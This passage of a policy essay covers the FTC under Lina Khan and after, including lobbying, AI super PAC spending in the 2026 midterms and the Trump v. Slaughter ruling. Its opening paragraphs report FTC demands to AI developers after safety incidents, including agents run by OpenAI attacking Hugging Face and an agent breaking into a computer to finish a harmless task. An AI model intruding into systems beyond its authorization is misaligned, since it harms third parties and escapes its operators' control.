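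OpenAI and Anthropic received civil investigative demands on October 14. Each was more than 50 pages long, compared with about 20 pages for the one OpenAI received in 2023. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to make executives testify.

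The questions about safeguards resemble the Rite Aid case, in which the FTC accused the company of using a risky system without reasonable precautions. The questions about marketing point to a simpler case. If a company told customers that it controlled its agents and knew that it did not, the FTC could call that deceptive without having to prove how much harm the agents caused. Unlike the main federal hacking law, Section 5 also does not require someone to have gained access intentionally. Zweifel-Keegan adds in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the agency could hold developers to the safety commitments they made at the White House in September.

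Ferguson has argued that a company is responsible when it gives an AI agent an instruction and the agent carries it out. Zweifel-Keegan traces Ferguson's path to this position from his dissent in Rytr, where he defended a developer. The two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers decided what to do with its reviews, whereas OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It will be harder to assign responsibility when a customer gives an agent a harmless task and the agent breaks into a computer to complete it. Under the test the FTC adopted when it released Rytr from its order, the developer would be liable if it had reason to know this would happen. Each incident a developer discloses makes it harder for that developer to deny that it had reason to know.

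## Lobbying and politics: who opposed Khan, who defended her and what it changed

Amazon and Facebook each tried to disqualify Khan within a month of her arrival. Business groups later sued her agency, House Republicans investigated her, and two Democratic donors publicly asked Kamala Harris to replace her. None of this removed her, and she left because Donald Trump won the 2024 election and chose a Republican to run the FTC. Her opponents had more success in Congress, where heavy lobbying probably helped stop a bill on online platforms, and in court, where the US Chamber of Commerce got her agency's premerger form struck down.

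### The petitions to disqualify her

Amazon petitioned the FTC to recuse Khan on June 30, 2021, and Facebook did the same two weeks later. Both companies argued that she had already decided they were guilty, citing her writing and her work at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute and on the House investigation. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2021), Democrats in Congress replied that ethics law mainly concerns money and personal ties, and quoted Khan's testimony that she had neither.

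The FTC's secretary rejected Facebook's petition for Khan's recusal because no case against the company was pending before the commissioners, according to the agency's *Order Denying Petition for Recusal*. Facebook tried again in court after Khan voted for the fuller complaint over Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge Boasberg compared her vote to a prosecutor's decision to bring charges, and the law requires less neutrality of prosecutors than of judges. He saw no sign of personal animosity towards Facebook beyond her views on antitrust.

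Meta had a better argument in July 2022, when it asked the FTC to keep Khan out of decisions about its purchase of the fitness app maker Within. In an administrative case, the commissioners act as judges after the trial. Courts have held that a commissioner must step aside if a disinterested observer could conclude that she has "in some measure" decided a particular case before hearing it. The leading decision, from 1970, concerned an FTC chairman who had given a speech bearing on a case still before him.

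Khan declined to step aside, and the other commissioners voted without her to reject the petition, with the Republican Christine Wilson dissenting. The majority reasoned that an official may hold strong opinions about the law, and added that Khan's remarks concerned social networking and predated the Within deal.

The point about social networking doesn't fit all of Khan's remarks. In 2018 she said she hoped the FTC would look closely at Facebook's next acquisition and block it. She also wrote, in response to an article about Facebook's conduct in virtual reality, that enforcers should prevent a repeat. She had not formed a view of a deal that didn't yet exist, but she had come closer to doing so than the majority acknowledged.

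A different precedent, from 1966, could have caused Khan more trouble. An appeals court threw out an FTC order because the chairman had earlier investigated the same facts as a lawyer for a Senate subcommittee. Khan had done similar work on Amazon for the House. But the FTC sued Amazon in federal court, where a judge will decide the case, so this problem did not arise.

The FTC's ethics official, Lorielle Pankey, advised Khan to stay out of the Within case. In an August 2022 memo quoted by Reason (2023), Pankey saw "a reasonable appearance concern with her participation". But she also concluded that taking part would not violate ethics rules and left the decision to Khan, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejected Ethics Advice for Khan Recusal on Meta Case* (2023).

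Pankey owned Meta shares. The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, found that her holding was worth between $15,001 and $50,000 (*RDP Asks FTC IG To Investigate Ethics Officer*, 2023). Federal rules generally exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in a company affected by an official's work, so even the lowest possible figure was just over the limit. The group asked the agency's inspector general to investigate. Konnath (2023) reported in *FTC Backs Ethics Chief Who Owned Meta Stock During Probe* that the FTC stood by Pankey.

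Pankey's Meta shares are a reason to ask whether she should have handled the matter, but they don't make her advice wrong. A purchase as small as Within could hardly have moved Meta's share price. Her advice was also moderate, and an official who wanted to avoid doubts about the agency's fairness could sensibly have followed it. Khan gave her opponents an argument by staying on the case and gained little, because the FTC dropped it in February 2023, before she had to rule on it.

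### Wilson's resignation and the fall in morale

Wilson, by then the only Republican commissioner, announced her resignation that same month in *The Wall Street Journal*. She accused Khan of "disregard for the rule of law and due process" and, according to *Reason*, scoffed at the idea that Khan could judge Meta impartially. The three Democrats replied that they had often disagreed with Wilson but respected her devotion to her beliefs.

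Her departure left the commission with only Democratic members for the next year, which helped Khan because nobody wrote dissents that companies could quote in court. But it also left the votes on suing Amazon and on the merger guidelines without Republican support, which made both look more partisan than they might have. Republicans rejoined the commission in spring 2024, after the Senate confirmed Ferguson and Holyoak.

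Khan also lost the confidence of many of her own staff. The FTC had long ranked near the top of the federal government's annual employee survey under presidents of both parties.

| Year | FTC staff with a favourable view of senior leaders |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 94.3% |
| 2021 | 51.7% |
| 2022 | 46.6% |

FTC officials attributed the decline to an unclear strategy, leaders who did not know how the agency worked, and disrespect for career staff. One of Khan's first decisions was to stop employees from speaking at public events. She lifted the ban in 2022 and apologized.

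About nine-tenths of the fall had happened by the 2021 survey, the first under Khan, so her later defeats in court cannot explain most of it. Early decisions like the speaking ban are a more likely cause. Some staff may also have disliked hearing that the agency's past work had failed, though any reformer with Khan's views would have had to say so in some form.

Khan told Congress in July 2023 that improving morale was a priority. In that year's survey, employee satisfaction regained more than half of what it had lost. The agency also won most of its large merger trials after that, although those cases were stronger to begin with.

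### The Chamber of Commerce goes to court

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, began an open campaign against Khan in November 2021. Its president, Suzanne Clark, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the FTC had gone to war against business and that "we have to go to war back". The Chamber sent the agency dozens of requests for records. It also attacked the FTC for counting what it called zombie votes, which the Democrat Rohit Chopra had cast by email before he left the commission. His departure left two Democrats and two Republicans, so Khan could not have won some of those votes without him.

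The campaign embarrassed the agency but didn't slow it much. Lawsuits by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had more effect. In 2024 the Chamber joined the case, brought by a tax services company called Ryan, that ended the FTC's ban on non-compete clauses. The FTC under Andrew Ferguson dropped its appeal in September 2025. The Chamber also led the suit that ended the longer premerger form, and it now supports Meta in the Instagram appeal.

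The Chamber probably made little difference to the fate of the non-compete rule. Ryan had already sued, the judge relied on the limits of the FTC's statute, and Ferguson had voted against the rule as a commissioner. The premerger form is better evidence of the Chamber's influence, because commissioners from both parties supported it and the agency would probably still be using it if the Chamber and its allies had not sued.

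### The platform bill

Khan's supporters in Congress tried to change the law she enforced. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in October 2021. The bill would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depended on them. Khan had proposed a similar remedy in her 2017 article, requiring platforms to serve everyone on equal terms. The bill would have let the FTC challenge Amazon's search rankings, for example, without first proving that Amazon had a monopoly.

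The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022. Apple's Tim Cook and Google's Sundar Pichai met members of the committee, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022). Chris Coons, a Democrat on the committee, described "very forceful lobbying" and said every senator had seen dozens of television ads, emails and social media posts. He also sympathized with some of the companies' concerns, including that the bills could help China.

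Fortune (2022) reported in September that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021. AppleInsider later described this as money spent against the platform bills, but the figure appears to cover all their lobbying. The four companies alone had reported more than $50 million of lobbying in 2020, before the bills existed. If the $95 million covers the 18 months to June 2022, it comes to about $63 million a year including the trade groups, so much of it was probably ordinary spending.

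Advertising is a better sign of how much the companies cared about the bill. Next TV's *Sponsors Urge Action on Bipartisan Big Tech Competition Bill* reports that Klobuchar put their ad spending at about $70 million in a year. As the bill's sponsor, she had a reason to stress the figure, but Coons's account also suggests an unusually large campaign.

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer never held a vote on the bill. He said it lacked the support to pass, while its sponsors insisted they had enough votes. *Big Tech’s Big Money Inside Game to Block Legislation*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, calls the outcome "a simple story" of companies using profits from their market power to protect it.

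The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Schumer had little time before the midterm elections. Four Democratic senators wanted changes because they feared the bill would make it harder for platforms to remove harmful posts. The companies made the same argument, but the senators may have believed it without being lobbied. The bill never came to a vote, so nobody can count how many senators the lobbying persuaded.

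Still, this is the strongest case for the influence of lobbying during Khan's term. The bill had passed committee with support from both parties, and no court ruling or election stood in its way. The companies spent heavily on ads and met the senators who would decide, some of whom then repeated the companies' concerns. Congress did pass two milder measures that December. One raised the fees for filing large mergers, and the other let state attorneys general keep their antitrust cases in the courts they had chosen. Neither changed how a platform ranks its own products. The companies probably only had to make the vote uncertain enough for Schumer to spend the Senate's time on something else, rather than win over a majority.

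### Congressional Republicans investigate

Republicans took control of the House in January 2023. On July 13, two days after a court released the ruling that let Microsoft buy Activision, Khan testified before the House Judiciary Committee. Its chairman, Jim Jordan, accused the FTC of harassing Twitter, whose privacy practices it was examining after Elon Musk bought the company. Republicans also suggested she was bringing weak cases in the hope that losing them would persuade Congress to strengthen the law. Khan denied bringing cases she expected to lose but accepted that her approach carried risks.

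The committee's Republicans were divided over Khan. Ken Buck of Colorado said his colleagues tolerated members of Congress who traded shares on inside knowledge, yet tried to restrict Khan because she had written a law review article. Matt Gaetz of Florida urged her to keep investigating Amazon's Ring cameras and Kochava, a company that sells location data, and to tell Congress if she needed new laws.

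Congress could also hurt the agency by limiting its budget. Khan asked for $590 million for 2024, and Congress gave the FTC about $426 million, slightly less than the year before. The two parties had agreed to limit spending across the government that year, so the FTC might have received much the same amount under another chair, though the cut is also consistent with Republican hostility towards Khan.

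On October 31, 2024, five days before the presidential election, the Republican staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability published a 59-page report, *The Federal Trade Commission Under Chair Lina Khan*. They had interviewed senior FTC officials, including the heads of its competition, consumer protection and economics bureaus. They accused Khan of trying to deter "all mergers of any kind", working with European regulators to stop deals she could not block under American law, and driving away experienced staff.

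The staff's criticism of merger policy had some basis. In 2021 the commission withdrew its guidelines on vertical mergers and did not replace them for over two years, leaving companies less certain about which deals it would challenge. But Khan's FTC and the Justice Department together challenged fewer than 2% of reported deals in 2022 and 2023, which makes the claim that she opposed every merger hard to accept.

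The staff also accused Khan of giving up the FTC's independence. In July 2021 President Biden had signed an executive order on competition that made her a member of a new White House council and proposed work on non-compete clauses, merger guidelines and much else. The order only "encouraged" the FTC to consider these steps, and Khan had favoured such steps before she took office, so her agreement with Biden is weak evidence that he directed her. But she described the agency as being at the forefront of a "whole-of-government effort", which is an odd way to describe a body that was supposed to act independently of the president. Trump later took far more direct control of the FTC by dismissing its Democratic commissioners.

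NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, welcomed the staff's findings and, in *New Oversight Report Delivers More Devastating Details of FTC Under Khan*, cited them as proof that members of Congress were losing patience with Khan. The investigation gave her critics material but led to no legislation, and five days later the election decided who would choose the next chair.

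### Harris's donors

Some of the pressure on Khan came from her own party. In July 2024, soon after Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic presidential candidate, the investor Reid Hoffman said on CNN that Khan was waging war on American business and that he hoped Harris would replace her. Barry Diller, the chairman of the internet company IAC, also called for her removal.

Both men donated to Democrats, and both had business before the FTC. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and had co-founded Inflection, the startup whose staff Microsoft had hired that March. The press had reported an FTC inquiry into that deal the month before he spoke. IAC owned Care.com, which agreed in August 2024 to pay $8.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled people looking for care work. Neither connection proves a motive, since many executives without a case at the agency also disliked Khan's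 merger policy.

Harris did not publicly promise to keep Khan or to replace her. Progressives warned against replacing her, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez threatened "an out and out brawl" if anyone tried. Khan's term had expired that September, but she could stay until the Senate confirmed a successor, so Harris could have delayed the decision for months. Because Harris lost, it never became clear whether the donors could have influenced her decision.

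### Why her Republican supporters could not keep her

Khan had more Republican support than most Democratic officials did. Twenty-one Republican senators voted to confirm her. In February 2024 JD Vance, then a senator, said she was one of the few people in the Biden administration doing a good job. Matt Gaetz and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also praised her, and journalists began calling such Republicans "Khanservatives". They saw the largest technology companies as a threat to small businesses and conservative speech, and wanted a government strong enough to confront those companies.

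Khan's Republican admirers did not agree with her about much else. She thought concentrated power was dangerous in any industry, whereas many of them were mainly concerned about how platforms moderated users' posts. Few of them supported her non-compete rule. They were also a minority in the party and were losing members. Buck left Congress in March 2024, and Gaetz resigned that November.

The simplest reason Khan didn't stay is that presidents normally choose an FTC chair from their own party. Trump announced in December 2024 that he would promote Ferguson, who was already a commissioner and did not need Senate confirmation. Ferguson had reportedly campaigned for the job with a one-page document in which he promised to reverse Khan's "anti-business agenda", end her "war on mergers" and hold large technology companies accountable. Trump could therefore satisfy Republican critics of those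 companies without keeping Khan.

This also helps explain why the FTC has since kept most of what Republicans liked about Khan's work, including the cases against Amazon and Meta, but given up the non-compete rule. Her Republican supporters may have helped make those cases acceptable to the party, although both originated in Trump's first term.

### What the technology companies got from Trump

Several technology leaders moved towards Trump before the election. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed him in July 2024, and Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect him and other Republicans. After Trump won, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million to his inauguration, and Cook and OpenAI's Sam Altman each personally gave the same amount. Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Pichai sat near Trump at the ceremony.

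If these gestures were meant to end the FTC's cases, they failed in the two most important, against Meta and Amazon. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had lobbied Trump and offered the FTC $450 million to settle the Instagram case. The agency had asked for $30 billion and later indicated it would accept $18 billion with conditions. Meta raised its offer to about $1 billion, and the trial began that month. Meta won, and the FTC has appealed. The agency also sued Amazon again less than a year after the Prime settlement.

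The election explains the decision to release the AI writing company Rytr from its order better than lobbying does. The decision looks like a favour to the industry, whose trade group SIIA had objected to the case, but Ferguson had dissented from the case at the start and needed no persuasion to undo it once he had the votes.

The evidence of lobbying influence is stronger in a Justice Department case. In January 2025 the department's Antitrust Division sued to block Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment. Hewlett Packard Enterprise hired consultants close to Trump, and they met department officials. The government settled in June, days before the trial. The department then fired two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, said publicly that well-connected lobbyists had decided the outcome. The department defended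 the settlement on its merits.

The Juniper evidence includes known meetings, a change of position without a court ruling, and the account of Alford, an official who was there and blames lobbying. He had been fired and may have been bitter, but his account is still better evidence of influence than a donation followed by a favourable decision. There is no similar evidence in the FTC's conduct towards Amazon and Meta, because the agency kept fighting both companies after they had gained access to the president.

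### AI money in the 2026 midterms

By 2026 AI companies and their investors had become large political donors. They gave mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. They were fighting over AI regulation, not Khan or antitrust, but Congress also decides the FTC's powers and budget.

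The industry is divided. A network called Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among its largest donors. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

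The results below come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
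| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
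| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost the general election |

Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and his race drew more AI money than any other. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for Leading the Future. Public First's candidate lost even though the network had spent nearly twice as much as its opponent.

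After that primary the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its money for November into safe seats, where a network can report a high success rate without affecting any result. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, advertised a 92% success rate in the same elections, but according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, it won only 10 of the 18 competitive races it entered.

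*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to AI data centres helped shape important races. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline". Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

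These losses show that the money could not overcome a bad year for Republicans, though Graham might have lost by more without it. Donations can also influence Congress without changing an election, if a member avoids a bill because a wealthy network might oppose them next time. That influence is hard to see in election results, and it should weaken if the network keeps losing. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and still had just over $20 million after the vote, so it can try again in 2028.

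### Khan in New York

Khan returned to Columbia Law School after leaving the FTC and became head of its new Center for Law and the Economy in April 2026. Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, made her a co-chair of his transition team when he won the New York mayoral election in November 2025, and she became one of his close advisers.

In July 2026 Mamdani named Khan chair of the board of the New York City Economic Development Corporation, which manages many of the city's deals with developers and other businesses. The board must approve the corporation's projects, which have included Hudson Yards and the city's ferries. Critics have long accused the corporation of being too close to business (Kim 2026, *Mamdani to appoint antitrust crusader Lina Khan*). Mamdani chose Anthony Shorris, a former partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, as its president at the same time, which some observers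 took as a gesture to business leaders.

Shorris runs the corporation day to day, while Khan and the board guide its strategy. Khan started on September 30, and Tissera and Donaldson (2026) call her role "pretty low-profile" in *Lina Khan starts at the EDC today*. She can question the terms of the city's deals with large companies, but she cannot enforce antitrust law against them.

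## The dismissal of the Democratic commissioners and Trump v. Slaughter

On March 18, 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. The FTC Act let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump accused them of none of these. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional. A president can now dismiss a commissioner for any reason, including a disagreement about whether to sue a company.

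### What the dismissals changed

Even without the dismissals, Republicans would have had a majority on the commission within a month. It had three Democrats and two Republicans when Trump returned to office in January 2025. He made Andrew Ferguson chairman on his first day, and Khan gave up her seat a few weeks later, as former chairs usually do. Trump had already nominated Mark Meador, a Republican antitrust lawyer, to replace her, and the Senate confirmed Meador by 50 votes to 46 on April 10, according to Axios (2025).

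The absence of Democrats mattered more after November 17, 2025, when the Republican Melissa Holyoak left to become interim US attorney in Utah.

| Event | Republicans and Democrats | If Slaughter and Bedoya had stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Khan resigns, early 2025 | 2–2 | 2–2 |
| Trump dismisses the Democrats, March 2025 | 2–0 | 2–2 |
| Meador joins, April 2025 | 3–0 | 3–2 |
| Holyoak leaves, November 2025 | 2–0 | 2–2 |

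Ferguson and Meador could act alone because the FTC had changed its rules to let two commissioners form a quorum, according to the law firm Reed Smith. They released the AI writing company Rytr from its order and approved the proposed policy statement on state AI laws. If both Democrats had still been in office, each decision would have needed a Democratic vote unless Trump had first filled Holyoak's seat. The Democrats' dismissal also left nobody to publish dissents like those Ferguson and Holyoak wrote under Khan.

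### The precedent from 1935

Slaughter and Bedoya sued, relying on a Supreme Court decision about their own agency. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who opposed much of the agency's work. Humphrey refused to accept the dismissal and died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

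In 1926, *Myers v. United States* had let presidents dismiss executive officials. The Supreme Court avoided applying that precedent to the FTC in 1935 by holding that the commission exercised no executive power. The justices called its work "quasi-legislative" when it filled in the details of a law or reported to Congress, and "quasi-judicial" when it decided cases or advised courts. Congress later gave the leaders of dozens of other agencies similar protection from dismissal.

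In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) considered the law clear and ruled for Slaughter. Bedoya had formally resigned by then, which ended his part of the case. An appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, but on September 8 Chief Justice John Roberts temporarily let Trump keep Slaughter off the commission (Fortune, 2025). Later that month the full Supreme Court extended Roberts's order and agreed to hear the case before the appeals court had decided it.

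### How the majority reached its decision

Roberts wrote the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). He started from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. A president cannot enforce every law personally, so other officials have to help. Roberts reasoned that if the president could not dismiss them, they could use presidential power against the president's wishes, and voters would not know whom to blame. He found support in the debates of 1789, when Congress created the first government departments, and in *Myers*.

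Roberts then identified three kinds of executive power at the FTC. It makes binding rules, including rules on what companies must disclose before a merger. It investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house. It also sues in federal court for injunctions, refunds and penalties. He cited as an example of such a suit the $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon over Prime, in a case Khan's FTC had begun.

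That left the 1935 precedent. Roberts considered the four factors the court uses when deciding whether to overrule itself:

- **Reasoning.** He thought the word "quasi" merely disguised the fact that investigating and prosecuting companies is executive work.
- **Consistency with other cases.** In 1988 the court had acknowledged that even the FTC's powers of 1935 would now count as executive. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the precedent to new kinds of agency.
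- **Workability.** Lower courts disagreed about which agencies the precedent covered.
- **Reliance.** Congress had designed agencies around the precedent, but Roberts did not accept that it could gain a right to the president's power by doing so.

Roberts left the Federal Reserve out of the decision. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court upheld removal protection for the Fed's governors. It compared the Fed to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy in the country's early decades without full presidential control. Roberts also left open whether *Slaughter* applies to judges on specialized bodies such as the Tax Court.

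### What the dissent answers

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, disputed the history. The only removal power the Constitution mentions is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. During the ratification campaign, Alexander Hamilton wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officials. Roberts replied that "displace" might have meant "replace", and that Hamilton later took a broader view of the president's power.

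Sotomayor also read *Myers* more narrowly. The law in that case had required the Senate to agree before a president dismissed a postmaster, while the FTC Act only limited the president's reasons for dismissing a commissioner. Congress had been writing limits like these since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted them.

She replied that the FTC could already investigate companies, make rules and bring enforcement actions in 1935. If the powers Congress added later were the problem, she said, the court could have struck those down and kept the commissioners' protection from removal.

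Roberts has the better argument about the Court's 1935 reasoning. An agency that sues a company for billions of dollars is enforcing the law in any ordinary sense, and Sotomayor did not really defend the claim that the FTC has no executive power. But her objection to the exception for the Federal Reserve is hard to answer. The Fed also enforces the law against private companies, and it can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. If this work is executive when the FTC does it, the same is true for the Fed, so the exception depends more on the Fed's historical origins than on what it does.

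### What the ruling leaves in place

The FTC keeps its powers under more than 80 statutes, and the ruling did not end its cases against Amazon and Meta. The commission's structure is otherwise unchanged. But the limit of three members from one party no longer guarantees the other party representation, because a president can dismiss that party's members and leave their seats empty.

The ruling could affect the FTC's in-house trials more than its lawsuits. A company that loses before an administrative law judge appeals to the commissioners, whom the president can now dismiss if they seem likely to vote against his wishes. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a concurrence that the agency can still judge disputes in-house, "but now the house is white". Ferguson prefers to challenge mergers in federal court, which reduces this problem for those cases.

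Congress could still respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that lawmakers could take powers away from agencies, require a minimum number of members before they act, or require a supermajority vote. A supermajority rule would protect the minority party only if a quorum rule also kept the president from leaving its seats empty. Gorsuch pointed out that a president would probably veto any such law, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

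Gorsuch would rather have the courts stop agencies from exercising power that he thinks belongs to Congress or to judges. He gave Khan's ban on non-compete clauses as one example of agencies' ambition. If other justices agree, the FTC could lose some of its powers after all.

According to *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026), the ruling also prevents Congress from creating an independent federal agency for AI, a popular idea.

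### Orders from the White House

Trump began taking control of the FTC before he dismissed its Democratic commissioners. In February 2025 he signed Executive Order 14215, which required most independent agencies to submit important rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretation of the law. Ferguson did not resist, and when the Senate confirmed Meador that April, he welcomed Meador to "the Trump-Vance FTC" in an FTC announcement.

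Later orders were more specific. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) describes how Trump's AI Action Plan led to the Rytr decision and how he ordered the statement on state AI laws in December 2025. The plan and the order gave the FTC firmer instructions than President Biden's 2021 order on competition, which House Republicans had cited as evidence that Khan had given up the agency's independence.

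The commission approved the proposed statement two days after the Supreme Court ruled. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, notes that the statement closely follows the administration's AI policy. The ruling probably did not prompt the approval, because Trump had asked for the statement six months earlier and both remaining commissioners were willing to issue it. Still, the episode shows that a president can set the agency's agenda in some detail, though not that the White House decides which companies the FTC sues.

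### Investigating critics of the media

The proposed AI statement objects to "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI output. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, warns that this could take the FTC beyond false advertising and into speech with strong constitutional protection. Ferguson's investigations of organizations that criticize or rate the media had already raised this problem.

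Ferguson suspected that advertisers, their agencies and outside groups had coordinated against conservative media and Elon Musk's social network X. Under antitrust law, an advertiser may stop buying ads on a website for any reason, but if competing advertisers agree to stop together, their agreement may be an illegal boycott.

In May 2025 the FTC sent a civil investigative demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. The group had reported in 2023 that ads on X were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts, and several large advertisers then left X. Media Matters sued, and Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington blocked the demand that August. She found that the FTC was probably retaliating against the group for protected speech, and based this partly on public remarks by people Ferguson had hired. An appeals court declined in October to suspend her order.

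The FTC demanded documents in 2025 from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites. The agency also set conditions on a $13.5 billion merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, under which Omnicom agreed not to steer ads away from publishers because of their political views unless a client asked it to. NewsGuard says the final order, which the FTC changed after the conservative broadcaster Newsmax complained, effectively stops Omnicom from using its ratings. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, alleging that the agency had violated its freedom of speech.

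The FTC can legitimately investigate a boycott even if the participants had political motives. But the Omnicom order restricted NewsGuard's business without the agency having to prove that a boycott took place. Omnicom wanted its merger approved and had little reason to fight for a supplier. Holyoak objected that the Rytr settlement rested on a claim a court would probably reject, and the same objection applies here.

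Khan's FTC faced a similar accusation over its investigation of Twitter. But Twitter was already under an FTC privacy order, which gave the agency a reason to investigate regardless of anyone's opinions.

### The Juniper settlement as a warning

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has always been under the president's control, so its recent history suggests what could happen at the FTC. The clearest example is the settlement over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks, which Roger Alford, a dismissed antitrust official, blamed on well-connected lobbyists.

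The department had sued because the merged company and Cisco would together have controlled more than 70% of the American market for wireless networks used by large organizations. In the settlement, Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreed to sell a line of networking products aimed mainly at small businesses and to license some of Juniper's software to competitors. It kept Juniper, although the department's main concern had been the loss of Juniper as a competitor for large customers.

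Officials told reporters that intelligence agencies wanted a stronger American competitor to China's Huawei. That could explain why the government dropped its opposition, but not why the company needed consultants close to Trump.

Gail Slater, who ran the Antitrust Division and had advised JD Vance, left in February 2026 after months of reported conflict with the department's leaders. Her departure fits Alford's account but is weaker evidence than his testimony, because she and her superiors disagreed about more than one case.

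The public learned about the lobbying partly because the Justice Department's antitrust settlements need a judge's approval under the Tunney Act. The judge in the Juniper case let Democratic attorneys general take part in the review and question the deal. The Tunney Act does not cover the FTC, whose commissioners approve their own settlements of administrative cases. Minority commissioners used to be a safeguard because they could object in public, but the FTC no longer has any.

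### Accountability or bargaining

Supporters of the ruling can point out that Humphrey, as Gorsuch recounts, was a loyal Republican with ties to timber companies that had disliked an FTC investigation. In 1935, removal protection therefore helped a business-friendly commissioner against a president who wanted tougher regulation. Supporters add that the FTC was never free of politics, since presidents chose its chairs and its policy changed sharply when Khan arrived. They argue that if the agency's policy will follow elections anyway, voters should at least know that the president is responsible for it.

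Before the ruling, Gavil and Kovacic (2025) defended commissioners' protection from removal without cause in *A Defense of the “For Cause” Termination Provisions*. Kovacic, a Republican, had chaired the agency under President George W. Bush. Sotomayor warned in her dissent that decisions would come to depend on who was "disfavored or owed a favor" by those in power. Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, saw a similar danger. He wrote that a company that had fallen out with the White House might escape one agency's investigation, only to face a hostile rule or prosecution from another.

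The risk is greatest in cases against rich companies. Suppose a company has a 25% chance of losing a case that would cost it $8 billion. Its expected loss is $2 billion, so it could spend hundreds of millions on lobbying and still come out ahead if that ended the case. When the president could not fire commissioners at will, the company would have had to persuade three of the five, but now persuading the president may be enough.

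There is no public evidence that the FTC has made such a bargain with Amazon or Meta, and it has continued its cases against both. But even while a case continues, a president can gain influence that rarely leaves a record, because a company that fears the next decision has reason to please him.

The accountability argument is stronger for broad policies that voters can see and judge, such as whether to ban non-compete clauses, than for individual cases. Few people will choose a president because of the terms of one merger settlement, and those who would may never learn how the parties reached it. Congress could address this without restoring removal protection, for instance by requiring the FTC to disclose White House contacts about a case or by extending the Tunney Act to its settlements.

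### What the next president could do

The ruling would help a president who wanted to revive Khan's programme. Meador's term runs until September 2031, so under the old law he could have stayed for more than two and a half years after the next president takes office in January 2029. That president can now dismiss him on the first day. TechFreedom, a technology policy group that had urged the court to keep the protection, warns that neither party can be sure the other won't use these powers against it.

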